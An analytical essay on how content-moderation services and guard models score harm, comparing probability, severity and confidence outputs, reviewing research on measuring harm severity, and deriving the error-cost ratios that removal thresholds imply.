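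OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the model's scores as calibrated, so that they more accurately represent the probability that content violates the policy. OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, calls them the model's confidence. The guide doesn't give the thresholds for flagging content, but two examples suggest that they differ by category. In the guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. In a forum thread titled *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported an image that the service had flagged for violence at 0.35. If the service applied the same thresholds to both images, the threshold for violence is at most 0.35 and the threshold for graphic violence is above 0.37.

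The developer also asked whether a 50% score for sexual content meant "basically pornography or a woman in a short skirt". The score doesn't show which, because a mid-range probability is as ambiguous for sexual content as it is for toxicity.

OpenAI builds some severity into its list of categories through subcategories such as threatening harassment, graphic violence and self-harm instructions. A developer could tolerate harassment but block threats. However, the classifier does worse on all seven subcategories than on their parent categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. Harassment gets 0.83 and threatening harassment 0.64, while self-harm gets 0.84 and self-harm instructions 0.67. Part of the gap may arise because this measure tends to fall when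 there are fewer positive examples, but a developer who relies on the subcategories to catch the worst content should expect more mistakes.

### One message, four numbers

Suppose a stranger writes to a journalist, "I know which bus your daughter takes." These services return four kinds of output, and each could describe that message differently. The values below are invented.

| Kind of output | Question it answers | Value for the message | Where developers get it |
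|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How often are messages like this really threats? | 0.3 | Google; OpenAI, as described in 2024 |
| Severity | How much harm would it do? | High | Microsoft; Google's cloud service |
| Strength of match | How closely does it fit the written definition of a threat? | 0.4 | Amazon's severity score |
| Model confidence | How strongly does the classifier favour "threat"? | 0.05 | Amazon's standard filters; OpenAI's current guide |

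The probability is 0.3 because most people who write such a sentence are parents or teachers arranging a school run. Severity is high because a real threat to a child is serious. The match is weak because the sentence doesn't mention violence. The classifier's confidence is even lower, and wrong, because its training data included few veiled threats. A calibrated classifier's confidence would equal the probability.

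With these values, a rule that blocks at a probability of 0.5 and a rule that blocks at a match of 0.6 would both allow the message. Google's either-score rule would block it, because the severity score alone is enough.

Vendors don't separate severity, probability, confidence and degree of match. Google defines probability as the model's confidence, and AWS explains confidence as likelihood. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* describes levels of severity but calls the top one a "6 (100%) match severity level", as if it were a degree of match.

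Even a true severity level depends on probabilities the developer doesn't see. Microsoft uses multiclass classifiers, which typically calculate a probability for each level before choosing one. If such a classifier picked the most likely level, and assigned the bus message a 70% probability of being safe and a 30% probability of being high severity, the developer would see only "safe", the same result as for a cake recipe. Google's pair of scores is more useful in this respect, despite the crude rule for combining them.

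### Is "medium" equally bad in every category?

Microsoft's own examples suggest that its severity tiers don't measure the consequences of showing the text. Its medium examples are a statement that old people shouldn't get jobs, especially with computers (hate), "We both climaxed at the same time" (sexual content), "Go kill yourself, you are worthless" (self-harm), and advice to shoot a stranger in another city (violence). If the tiers measured consequences, the sexual example and the advice to shoot a stranger would not share one. A developer who raised all four thresholds to high, perhaps to stop blocking love scenes, would also let through the advice on murder, but not instructions for suicide, which are rated high.

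The *Transparency Note* uses the same wording for each tier in all four categories, which implies a common scale. But it defines medium partly as promoting harm "at medium intensity", which is circular and doesn't establish whether the tiers are comparable. None of the four vendors claims in its guide that a tier or score means the same amount of harm in one category as in another, so there's little basis for adding or averaging tiers across categories.

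Some companies that build on these services set thresholds separately for each category. The defaults in WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, a component for software that routes traffic to AI models, are 4 for hate and violence, 5 for sexual content and 3 for self-harm on Microsoft's eight-level scale. WSO2 probably meant to be lenient about sex and careful about suicide. But its self-harm default would block Microsoft's example of level 3 text, in which a person asks for advice about thoughts of self-harm after a friend took his own life. Microsoft's default would allow it. Lowering a threshold makes a filter more cautious only if the additional texts it blocks are dangerous.

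### Guard models that grade harm

Some open guard models also return levels, and their developers have published their methods. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls these severity levels, but it defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is judged differently under different applications' policies. This definition describes disputed content, which can be mild or severe.

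The Qwen team had few examples of controversial text, so it created the labels automatically. It split its training data of more than 1.19 million examples into two halves. On each half, it trained a strict classifier and a loose one by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Both classifiers then labelled the other half, and the team marked a text "controversial" when the two disagreed. A larger Qwen model helped clean up the labels. The "controversial" tier therefore contains texts near the classifiers' boundary between safe and unsafe. The tier is closer to a measure of model confidence than of severity, and it doesn't record disagreement among people.

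The class is still useful, because a developer can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). For the largest version of Qwen3Guard, the choice changed F1, the combination of precision and recall, considerably on some sets of test prompts:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
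| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

The people who labelled these sets evidently drew the line in different places, so no single yes-or-no classifier could match them all. The team's reported average of 90.0 over seven English sets uses the better mode's score on each set. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing model, PolyGuard. Developers can choose the better mode only after labelling some of their own traffic, so 86 is the fairer figure for those who haven't. Both modes merge the middle class into one of the others, so these results don't show how accurately the model recognises controversial texts.

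BingoGuard comes closer to measuring severity. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, defined levels from 0 (safe) to 4 for a chatbot's answers on 11 topics, including weapons, privacy and profanity. They worked with ethics specialists and drew partly on Microsoft's guidelines. Seven properties of an answer determine its level:

- whether its intention is educational or malicious
- whether it discusses, instructs or endorses
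- whether it affects one person or a group
- whether it is harmful only in some contexts
- whether it reports facts or gives opinions
- whether it warns against the harm or supports it
- whether it is graphic

For invasions of privacy, a general discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and instructions that someone could act on immediately are level 4. Level 4 also covers harm to groups instead of individuals. Like Microsoft's scale, this one combines several factors in one number, but here a reader can see what they are.

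Most chatbots refuse to write harmful answers, so the researchers first trained a model to comply. Other models rewrote its answers at each of the four harmful levels, and human annotators kept the ones that fitted, between 273 and 502 per level. The researchers then trained a separate generator for each level to produce more answers. In the 2,600 training examples for severity, the label is the level of the generator that wrote the answer, so a classifier could learn to recognise a generator's style instead of the harm. Experts labelled all 988 test examples, but these came from the same rewriting process, so the test may not fully expose this problem.

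On the test set, the probability that guard models assigned to "unsafe" was only weakly correlated with the level the experts had chosen, which suggests that probability can't stand in for severity. The models were overconfident about the less severe answers, and existing ones had trouble detecting these. The researchers' model beat WildGuard, the strongest public competitor, by 4.3%. They also found that training on severity levels improved detection as well as grading, so graded labels can be useful even if the operator only wants a yes or no.

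BingoGuard doesn't solve the problem of comparing categories. It uses the same seven properties for every topic, which helps, but it defines the levels separately for each topic, so the worst profanity and the most usable instructions for making a weapon both get a 4.

### Filters that developers can't switch off

Developers can't choose a threshold for a few kinds of content. Google always blocks prompts and answers that its filters identify as child sexual abuse material, as well as answers that expose sensitive personal data such as national ID numbers. Its Gemini models also have built-in protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. All of these stay in place even if a developer turns off every adjustable filter.

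Microsoft includes child sexual abuse material in the high tier of its sexual category. Even the most permissive ordinary setting blocks content in that tier. According to *Configure content filters*, customers need approval to turn the filters off. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and Microsoft isn't currently accepting new managed customers.

OpenAI prohibits developers from submitting known child sexual abuse material at all, and from sending suspected material to its general moderation model. Approved organisations can use a separate image classifier. The general service does score text for sexual content involving minors, but as with its other scores, the developer's program has to act on the result.

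These fixed filters show which choices vendors won't leave to their customers, but they don't rank harms by severity. Possessing child abuse material is a crime in most countries, and leaked personal data creates its own legal risks. Google's fixed filters block answers that contain someone's bank account number, while its filter for hate speech that incites violence is adjustable and, on current models, off by default.

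## Can the severity of harm be measured on a common scale?

The severity of harm can be only partly measured on a common scale. People largely agree on which harms are the worst and which are the mildest, and for a single kind of harm, such as hate speech, researchers can estimate how far apart two texts are in severity. But nobody has built a scale on which a threat is reliably three times as bad as an insult. Criminologists began trying to build such a scale in the 1960s, and researchers who study online harm have run into many of the same problems.

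### What each type of scale allows

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual types of scale in 1946. An ordinal scale, such as low, medium and high, gives only an order, so any increasing numbers can label its levels. An interval scale also has equal steps. The change from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the change from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

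Averages need at least an interval scale. Suppose two platforms each have 100 harmful posts in three severity tiers:

| | Low | Medium | High | Average if the tiers are 1, 2, 3 | Average if the tiers are 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Platform B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Platform B looks worse when the tiers are labeled 1, 2 and 3, but platform A looks worse when the top label is changed to 10, even though every post stays in the same tier and the tiers stay in the same order. The ranking reverses once the top label passes 4, and the name "high" doesn't determine whether that label should be 3 or 10.

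Some comparisons don't depend on the labels. If one platform had a larger share of its posts at medium or above, and also a larger share at high, its average would be higher with any increasing labels. Here B has more posts at medium or above (60 against 20), but A has more at high (20 against 0), so which platform has the higher average depends on the labels. The median tier doesn't depend on them. It's low for A and medium for B, but it doesn't reflect A's 20 worst posts, which are probably the ones a regulator would ask about.

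Comparing total harm requires a stronger scale than comparing averages. Ten posts of severity 1 total 10, and four posts of severity 3 total 12. The zero point of an interval scale is arbitrary, so adding 1 to every label gives an equally valid scale, but the totals become 20 and 16, and the order reverses. Anyone weighing many mild harms against a few severe ones therefore needs a ratio scale. They also have to assume that severities add up, so that two equal harms are twice as bad as one.

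### Asking people for ratios

The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang wanted a crime index in which a murder would count for more than a petty theft. For *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), they used magnitude estimation, a method from the study of sensation in which people choose any number to express how strong something seems. *Measurement of Delinquency in Montreal* (Normandeau, 1966) describes how nearly 800 police officers, students and juvenile court judges rated 141 events. The final index used the answers of 105 students at the University of Pennsylvania. The average scores were 17 for stealing $1, 186 for rape and 449 for an assault that killed the victim. Sellin and Wolfgang divided each score by the one for stealing $1, which made the killing about 26 times as serious as the theft.

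The different groups of raters in Pennsylvania agreed closely, even on the numbers. Normandeau then repeated the final stage with 232 French Canadian students in Montreal. They broadly agreed with the Philadelphia students about which offences were worse, but when one offence scored three times as high as another in Philadelphia, it scored about five times as high in Montreal. Normandeau thought this difference was easy to overrate, because one city's scores predicted the other's quite accurately. That's good evidence for a shared order, and perhaps for more than an order. But the scores don't form a ratio scale common to both cities, because the ratios differ.

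The Montreal students may have cared more about serious crime, or they may just have chosen numbers with larger ratios between them. Pease, Ireson and Thorpe (1975) argue in *Modified Crime Indices for Eight Countries* that researchers can't assume the first explanation. They also show that dividing each score by the score for the $1 theft can create differences between countries. Suppose people in country A give the theft 10 and a killing 1,000, while people in country B give them 20 and 1,000. The killing then scores 100 in A and 50 in B, although the two countries disagree only about the theft.

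Sellin and Wolfgang also assumed that the seriousness scores of separate offences can be added together. In an earlier experiment by Pease and colleagues, only 32% of people thought that committing the same offence twice within a short time was twice as serious as committing it once. Adding the scores for two offences therefore doesn't predict how serious people will consider the pair, though people may still be able to judge the pair directly.

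The largest study of this kind was an American government survey of 60,000 people in 1977. Respondents scored crimes in proportion to the theft of a parked bicycle, which was set at 10. Each person rated 25 of 204 crimes. *The Severity of Crime* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 1984) lists combined scores from 0.2 for playing truant to 72.1 for a bomb that kills 20 people, and interprets a score of 20 as twice as serious as a score of 10. A bomb that kills one person scores 43.9, so on this interpretation nineteen more deaths make the crime only 64% more serious. People may have been judging the bomber more than the total harm. Sometimes the less harmful crime even scores higher. A bomb that injures one person scores 33.0, while one that injures 20 people scores 30.5. The Bureau suggests this happened because nobody saw all 204 crimes.

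Low sensitivity to scale is fairly common in moral judgement. Rottman and Young (2019) note that people usually condemn greater wrongs more harshly but in some contexts barely respond to magnitude or frequency. *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (Tan, Anderson and Basu) reports four experiments with 1,617 people in which the size of an act affected blame less than it affected praise.

Psychologists have also questioned whether people can judge such ratios. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) gave people six tasks of judging differences and ratios. A model in which people subtract one impression from another could explain all six tasks with a single set of values, but a model in which people judge ratios could not. *Problems with So-Called "Direct" Scaling* (1982) concludes that people judge a difference even when asked for a ratio, and that their answers grow roughly exponentially with that difference.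 Someone who feels that one crime is two steps worse than another might say "four times", and three steps might become "eight times". On this view, magnitude estimates are no better than an ordinal scale.

Ordinary rating scales can produce worse errors. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) reports nine experiments in which people rated a humiliating prank as just as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or even more immoral. People may have judged the prank relative to other pranks, just as they call a dog big relative to other dogs. These results disappeared when the researchers used magnitude estimation with an explicit moral benchmark. The benchmark can therefore be useful even if the numbers aren't true ratios. Moderation teams probably face the same problem when one group of raters grades insults and another grades threats, since each group may use "severe" for the worst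 content it sees.

Severity ratings also depend on the choice of benchmark. *Reluctance to Downplay*, which covers seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, found that people who start from a mild act readily condemn a worse one more strongly, but people who start from the worse act often condemn the milder one just as strongly. A scale anchored to a mild insult would therefore probably spread harms further apart than one anchored to a death threat.

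### Asking which text is worse

Another approach is to ask people which of two things is stronger or worse, instead of asking for numbers. A statistical model then estimates the intensities from their choices, as Junge and Reisenzein (2016) explain for emotions. Raters don't have to agree on what "severe" means, as long as they can tell which text is worse. For example, Shao and Crano (2026) had 227 people compare nine offences in *Measuring Perceptions of Crime Severity*.

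*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used a comparison method called best-worst scaling to score the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments. Raters saw four comments at a time and chose the most and least offensive. If a rater chose A as the most offensive and D as the least, those two choices ranked five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. Each comment appeared in eight groups of four, and six people judged each group, giving 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score is the share of its judgements in which raters chose it as most offensive, minus the share in which they chose it as least offensive. A comment chosen 30 times as most offensive and 6 times as least offensive would score (30 − 6) ÷ 48, or 0.5.

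To test the scores' reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the judgements in half at random and calculated scores from each half. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, so another group of similar raters would probably produce much the same scores. Asking raters to compare comments also reduces the effect of their getting used to abuse. A rater who has just read twenty vile comments may stop calling a moderately rude one offensive, but can still tell that it's ruder than a polite one.

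But agreement among raters doesn't show how much worse one comment is than another. If everyone agrees that a comment is slightly worse, they choose it every time, just as they would if it were far worse. The scores also depend on the other comments in the collection, so adding 1,000 death threats would lower the score of an insult. Hada and colleagues measured offensiveness, which can differ from harm. A comment that included "We should murder the families of terrorists", possibly as sarcasm, scored 0.50, while one asking someone called Kim whether he had finally grown a brain scored 0.52.

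Jigsaw's severity contest, which opened in 2021, used the simplest comparison, between two comments. Jigsaw explained that people set different thresholds for toxicity, and that majority votes on single comments discard meaningful information. Choosing the worse of two comments is much easier, although people often choose at random when neither is toxic. Contestants had to score about 14,000 comments, and SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* stresses that the middle of the range mattered as much as the extremes.

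The contest judged models only on how they ordered comments by severity, so a model that scored three comments 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would do as well as one that scored them 1, 50 and 9,000. Even a perfect result therefore wouldn't justify averaging the scores.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Comparisons avoid the problem that raters set the bar in different places. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, instead estimated where each rater's bar was and corrected for it. They paid 11,143 American crowd workers to label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The workers graded each comment on ten components of hate speech, including insult, disrespect, violence and genocide. The researchers combined these labels with a Rasch model, a type of model that examiners use to allow for hard questions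 and strict markers:

log(probability of label *k* ÷ probability of the label below it) = comment − component − rater − step

The comment term is the hate speech score, which is what the researchers want to measure. The component term reflects that some components, such as genocide, require a more hateful comment before people give a high label. The rater term is higher for people who are more reluctant to give high labels. The step term reflects how hard it is to move from one label to the next.

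Suppose a comment has a score of 1, the component has only the labels "no" and "yes", and the component and step terms are both 0. For a rater who readily sees hate, with a value of −1, the formula gives 1 + 1 = 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance of "yes". For a more reluctant rater, with a value of 1, it gives 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance of "yes". If the two raters disagree, neither answer has to be a mistake under the model. If two comments get the same average label from different people, the one judged by more reluctant raters gets the higher score.

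The model can place comments on a common scale only if it can distinguish a lenient rater from one who happened to see mild comments. Each rater therefore labelled 20 new comments and 6 from a shared reference set, and the design assigned each new comment to four raters. These overlaps connected all the raters in one network.

The result is meant to be an interval scale, on which one extra point always multiplies the odds of the higher label by about 2.7, wherever the comment starts. The researchers had defined eight levels in advance, from supportive speech to calls for genocide, but the scores were precise enough to distinguish only five or six. They also trained a language model, RoBERTa, to predict the scores from the text. Its predictions correlated at 0.84 with the scale, compared with 0.66 for Jigsaw's toxicity score and 0.42 for its identity attack score. RoBERTa had the advantage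 of training on this scale, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a toxicity score is a poor measure of how hateful a comment is.

Kennedy and colleagues come closer than the other projects to a real unit, but it is a unit of labelling, and a step that multiplies the odds of a label by 2.7 doesn't necessarily add the same amount of harm each time. The model also gives each rater a single level of strictness, although a rater may be strict about racism and lenient about sexism, or judge one dialect more harshly than another. The scale runs from hateful through neutral to supportive speech and has no point that means zero hate, so it can't show that one comment is twice as hateful as another. It also doesn't cover fraud, self-harm or child abuse.

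### How people rank different kinds of harm

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, asked 52 people to sort 20 categories of content from most to least severe and explain their reasons. Forty were experts, mostly in content moderation, and twelve were ordinary social media users. The researchers identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that make a harm better or worse:

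- whose perspective is considered: the person who posts, a viewer or the target
- what the person posting intended
- whether the person harmed had a choice
- the judge's own experience
- how many people are involved
- how urgent a response is
- how vulnerable the victims are
- whether the harm happens in public or in private

Nearly all participants ranked direct harm to children as the most severe. Most put it above coordinated attacks on many adults, even when they were thinking of a single child, so they weren't just counting victims. Other rankings depended heavily on who was judging. An engineer put hard drug sales at the bottom, reasoning that buyers know what they're doing, while a wowho belonged to support groups for mothers of addicts ranked them as highly severe. Participants also disagreed about whether harassment was worse in public or in private messages. Scheuerman and colleagues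 don't turn the dimensions into a score, and they warn that no type of harm is always worse than another. Physical harm, for example, isn't necessarily worse than emotional harm.

Much the same team did put numbers on severity in a survey of 1,696 Facebook users. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, recruited about 200 people in each of eight countries and covered 66 kinds of harmful content. Each person saw 33 and chose how much to fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers averaged the two amounts and ranked the 66 harms in each country. These are the median ranks for some broad categories in four of the countries, where 1 is the most severe:

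| Category | United States | Egypt | Turkey | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups | 5.5 | 18.5 | 9 | 18 |
| Financial harm | 15.5 | 22 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 27 | 15 | 42 | 23 |
| Sexual content | 32 | 21.5 | 37.5 | 43.5 |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | 42 | 48.5 | 31.5 | 23 |
| Spam and platform abuse | 59.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 56.5 |

Countries agreed most at the extremes. Harm to vulnerable groups, mainly children, had the most severe median rank in six of the eight countries, and spam and platform abuse came last in all eight. Clickbait was the mildest or second-mildest harm in every country. Countries sometimes disagreed widely about harms in the middle. The highest and lowest ranks were 45 places apart for both sexualised content involving minors and depictions of self-injury, and 43 apart for marijuana sales. Some of this is probably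 noise, because only about 100 people per country rated each harm, and a harm in the middle can move in either direction. The countries' rankings were still correlated, from 0.63 between Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 between India and the Philippines.

Jiang and colleagues found that when people rated the severity of content in money, the scores fitted an exponential curve in every country. On the fitted curves, severity doubled about every 24 places in the American ranking and every 46 in the Indian one. In the United States, images of child exploitation scored almost 15 times as high as clickbait in money, but only 1.88 times as high on a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was. The researchers conclude that ordinary rating scales understate how much worse the worst content is.

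The money scores show that five points leave too little room at the top, but the "15 times" figure is less reliable than it seems. To put everyone's answers on a common range, the researchers first subtracted each person's lowest answer, which preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between answers but changes their ratios. If someone fines three posts $100, $200 and $1,000, the third fine is 5 times the second, but it becomes 9 times the second after $100 is subtracted from each. The exponential curve also plots severity against rank, so its steepness depends on which 66 harms were in the survey. Critics of magnitude estimation argue that people turn differences into exponentially growing numbers whenever they choose amounts freely. If so, a curve like this could appear even if the harms felt evenly spaced.

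### Do different harms share a unit?

Better surveys may not solve the problem if some harms have no common unit. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* gives the example of a student who is strong in verbal skills and weak in maths. If achievement has two dimensions, a single line can't represent it. A single scale may likewise be unable to represent both losing $2,000 to a scam and receiving humiliating messages for a week. Anyone can choose weights for financial loss and humiliation and combine them into one score, but it's hard to see what about the two harms would make one set of weights correct.

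Suppose a moderator can't say which of these two harms is worse. If they were exactly equal, raising the loss to $2,100 should make the scam worse, yet the moderator would probably still be unsure. Someone who believes that harms lack a common unit can take this as evidence that the two aren't equal and that neither is worse. Someone who believes harms have a common unit can reply that the moderator just doesn't know enough. A person comparing two large jars of beans may not know which has more, and adding one bean won't help, but there's still a right answer. Because both explanations fit, the example doesn't settle whether harms have a common unit.

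Some psychological evidence supports a common scale. *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* argues that the mind represents severity as one general quantity, based on how long people took to compare pairs of 20 different wrongs. That would explain why people can rank such different harms. But a shared mental scale could still be inaccurate, and the surveys show that people often rate the same harm differently.

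A more practical reply is that anyone who has to act already compares harms. A moderator with one hour and two reports must open one first, and doing nothing is also a choice. Inconsistent choices can waste effort. Suppose one team can use an hour to remove either one threat or five scams, and it removes the threat. Another team can remove either one threat or two scams, and it removes the scams. Together they remove one threat and two scams. If they swapped priorities, they would remove one threat and five scams. A platform that wants less of both has a good reason to trade them off at a consistent rate, whether or not threats and scams share a natural unit.

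However, a forced choice doesn't necessarily show how much worse one harm is than another. The first team's choice would make sense whether a threat were as bad as 6 scams or 600. It could also reflect a legal duty, a manager's instruction or chance. Jigsaw's raters always named a worse comment, even when neither was toxic and they were guessing. Observing more choices would narrow the range, but someone who would never leave up one image of child abuse to remove any amount of spam has no finite exchange rate between the two. Even a precise rate would reflect the platform's priorities, which may not match the harm to victims.

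The rejoinder is right about what choices reveal, but many decisions don't need an exact magnitude. In the example of the two platforms, if a low-tier post counts as 1 and a medium one as 2, the ranking depends only on whether a high-tier post counts for more than 4. Someone unsure whether it counts for 10 or 100 can still conclude that platform A is worse, but someone unsure whether it counts for 3 or 5 can't rank the platforms. In that case, it would be better to publish the number of posts in each tier than an average.

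## What does a threshold say about the cost of each kind of error?

If a harm score is an accurate probability, the threshold for removal implies how many times worse a wrongful removal is than a miss. A threshold of 0.9 implies that it is nine times worse. Few scores in real use are accurate probabilities, though, and correcting them can show that a threshold that seems to protect speech favours removal.

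### Deriving the rule

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. An action's expected cost is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Costs don't have to be in money, and Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness.

Suppose a comment has probability *p* of being harmful. Leaving it up is a mistake only if it's harmful, so the expected cost is *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Removing it is a mistake only if it's harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, where C_wrong is the cost of a wrongful removal. The site should remove the comment when

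*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_wrong

The best threshold, *t*, is the probability at which the two sides are equal. Solving for *t*, and then for the ratio of the costs, gives

*t* = C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

C_wrong ÷ C_miss = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The second formula is the implied cost ratio.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | A miss is 9 times as bad as a wrongful removal |
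| 0.5 | 1 | The two errors are equally bad |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | A wrongful removal is 2.3 times as bad as a miss |
| 0.9 | 9 | A wrongful removal is 9 times as bad |
| 0.99 | 99 | A wrongful removal is 99 times as bad |

If 100 comments each have a 90% chance of being harmful, removing them all takes down about 10 harmless comments, and leaving them all up misses about 90 harmful ones. Someone who finds these two outcomes equally bad thinks one wrongful removal is as bad as nine misses. Small changes near the top of the scale matter a lot, since raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this ratio from 9 to 99.

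A threshold below 0.5 can also be sensible. Elkan points out that a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than annoying a customer.

C_miss is the extra cost of leaving a harmful comment up compared with removing it, so it includes only the harm that removal would prevent. If the target of a threat is the only person likely to see it and has already read it, removing it may prevent very little harm, however severe the threat. A site might still want to ban the sender, but that's a separate decision with its own costs.

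### How severity changes the threshold

If missing a harmful comment is *s* times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, the best threshold for removal is 1 ÷ (1 + *s*). Suppose missing a mild insult is a quarter as bad as a wrongful removal, and missing a credible threat is nine times as bad. The threshold is then 0.8 for mild insults and 0.1 for credible threats.

Under this rule, a site would remove the message "I know which bus your daughter takes", which had a 30% chance of being a real threat in the earlier example. The expected cost is 0.3 × 9, or 2.7, for leaving it up and 0.7 for removing it. A site with one cut-off of 0.7 for everything would leave it up. That cut-off makes sense only if *s* is about 0.43 in every category, which would mean that missing a threat is less than half as bad as wrongly removing a comment.

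A shared cut-off can suit harms of different severity if mistaking a comment for the more severe kind is also correspondingly worse. A threshold of 0.8 would suit both threats and insults if wrongly treating someone as having made a threat were 36 times as bad as wrongly removing a comment as an insult. That might be true if the site also banned the person and called the police, but it's hard to defend if the site only removes the comment.

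The rule multiplies severity by probability, unlike Google's default cloud filter, which blocks a response if either score reaches the threshold. If a response has a 1% chance of being harmful and a severity of 9, the expected cost is 0.09 for leaving it up and 0.99 for blocking it. A filter based on severity alone would still block it.

A rough estimate of severity is often enough to decide whether to remove a message. If missing a threat is 5 to 20 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold lies between 0.17 and 0.05, and the bus message is removed at either threshold. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, uses a ratio of 5 for toxic comments in general, which gives a threshold of 0.167, but calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment" and tests other ratios.

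### Two cut-offs that don't mean what they seem to

For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million tweets from conversations involving Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. They used Detoxify to look for toxic replies by Grok, with a cut-off of 0.9 for threats and 0.6 for obscenity. If Detoxify's scores were calibrated probabilities, these cut-offs would imply that a wrongful flag is 9 times as bad as a missed threat but only 1.5 times as bad as a missed obscenity. If a wrongful flag is equally bad in both categories, missing an obscenity would then be six times as bad as missing a threat.

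It's very unlikely that anyone involved believes this, but the cut-offs still affect the results. Migliarini and colleagues counted 150 obscene replies and no threats, and concluded that severe violations were virtually nonexistent. A threat that scored 0.8 wouldn't have counted. They also gave each reply only one label and appear to have checked for obscenity before threats, so they could have labelled a threat full of swearing as obscene instead. Three annotators read all 366 flagged replies, but that couldn't reveal threats the classifier had missed.

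The cut-offs came from Unitary, the company that made Detoxify. Unitary's *How to select thresholds* describes them as the values that maximised F1, which combines precision and recall, on the company's internal data. It also warns that Unitary's scores are uncalibrated and that each category needs its own threshold. For hate speech in videos, Unitary's "high precision" threshold, meant to minimise false alarms, is 0.44. If the scores were probabilities, a threshold below 0.5 would imply that a miss is worse than a false alarm, which is the opposite of what Unitary intends.

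The 0.9 cut-off is a sign of poor calibration. F1 is twice the number of harmful texts caught, divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number that are harmful. Flagging one more text with probability *p* of being harmful adds an average of 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cut-off for calibrated scores never needs to be above 0.5 to maximize F1. A best cut-off of 0.9 suggests that Unitary's scores run too high on its own data, so the six-to-one ratio probably reflects how the classifier assigns scores rather than anyone's view of threats and obscenity.

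Perspective's scores overstate the probability that a comment is toxic where toxic comments are rare, because Jigsaw normalised the scores to an even split of toxic and non-toxic comments. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) counts only 7.99% of about 2 million comments in that archive as toxic. At a base rate of 8%, as calculated earlier, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 17%. A cut-off of 0.7 is therefore less cautious about removal than it looks, since it would imply that a wrongful removal is 2.3 times as bad as a miss only if 0.7 were the actual probability.

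A site that removes comments with a 17% chance of being toxic is treating a miss as about 4.9 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Of every 100 comments scoring exactly 0.7, it would remove 83 harmless ones to catch 17 toxic ones. The operator may have meant to treat a wrongful removal as 2.3 times as bad as a miss, but that would require a cut-off of about 0.96. If only 1% of comments were toxic, a cut-off of 0.7 would imply that a miss was 42 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

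Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, which compared Perspective's scores with people's judgements of tweets sent to candidates before the UK's 2017 general election. They took 1,000 tweets spread evenly across Perspective's scale and had five annotators label each one. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to only a 20% chance that the majority called the tweet toxic, so a threshold there implies that a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal. But one annotator called 12 of the tweets toxic and another called 103 toxic, so the implied ratio also depends on whose judgement counts as correct.

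Newer classifiers can be just as misleading. Yadav tested a cheap, unnamed commercial model on comments from the same archive. When the model gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of human raters had called it toxic. If that share is the right probability, a threshold of 0.97 treats a wrongful removal and a miss as about equally bad. It would treat a wrongful removal as 32 times as bad if the model's probabilities were accurate.

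### Do thresholds reveal what people value?

We can't conclude from a high threshold for threats that a platform cares little about them, even if its scores are calibrated, because people choose thresholds for many reasons that have little to do with how bad the errors are.

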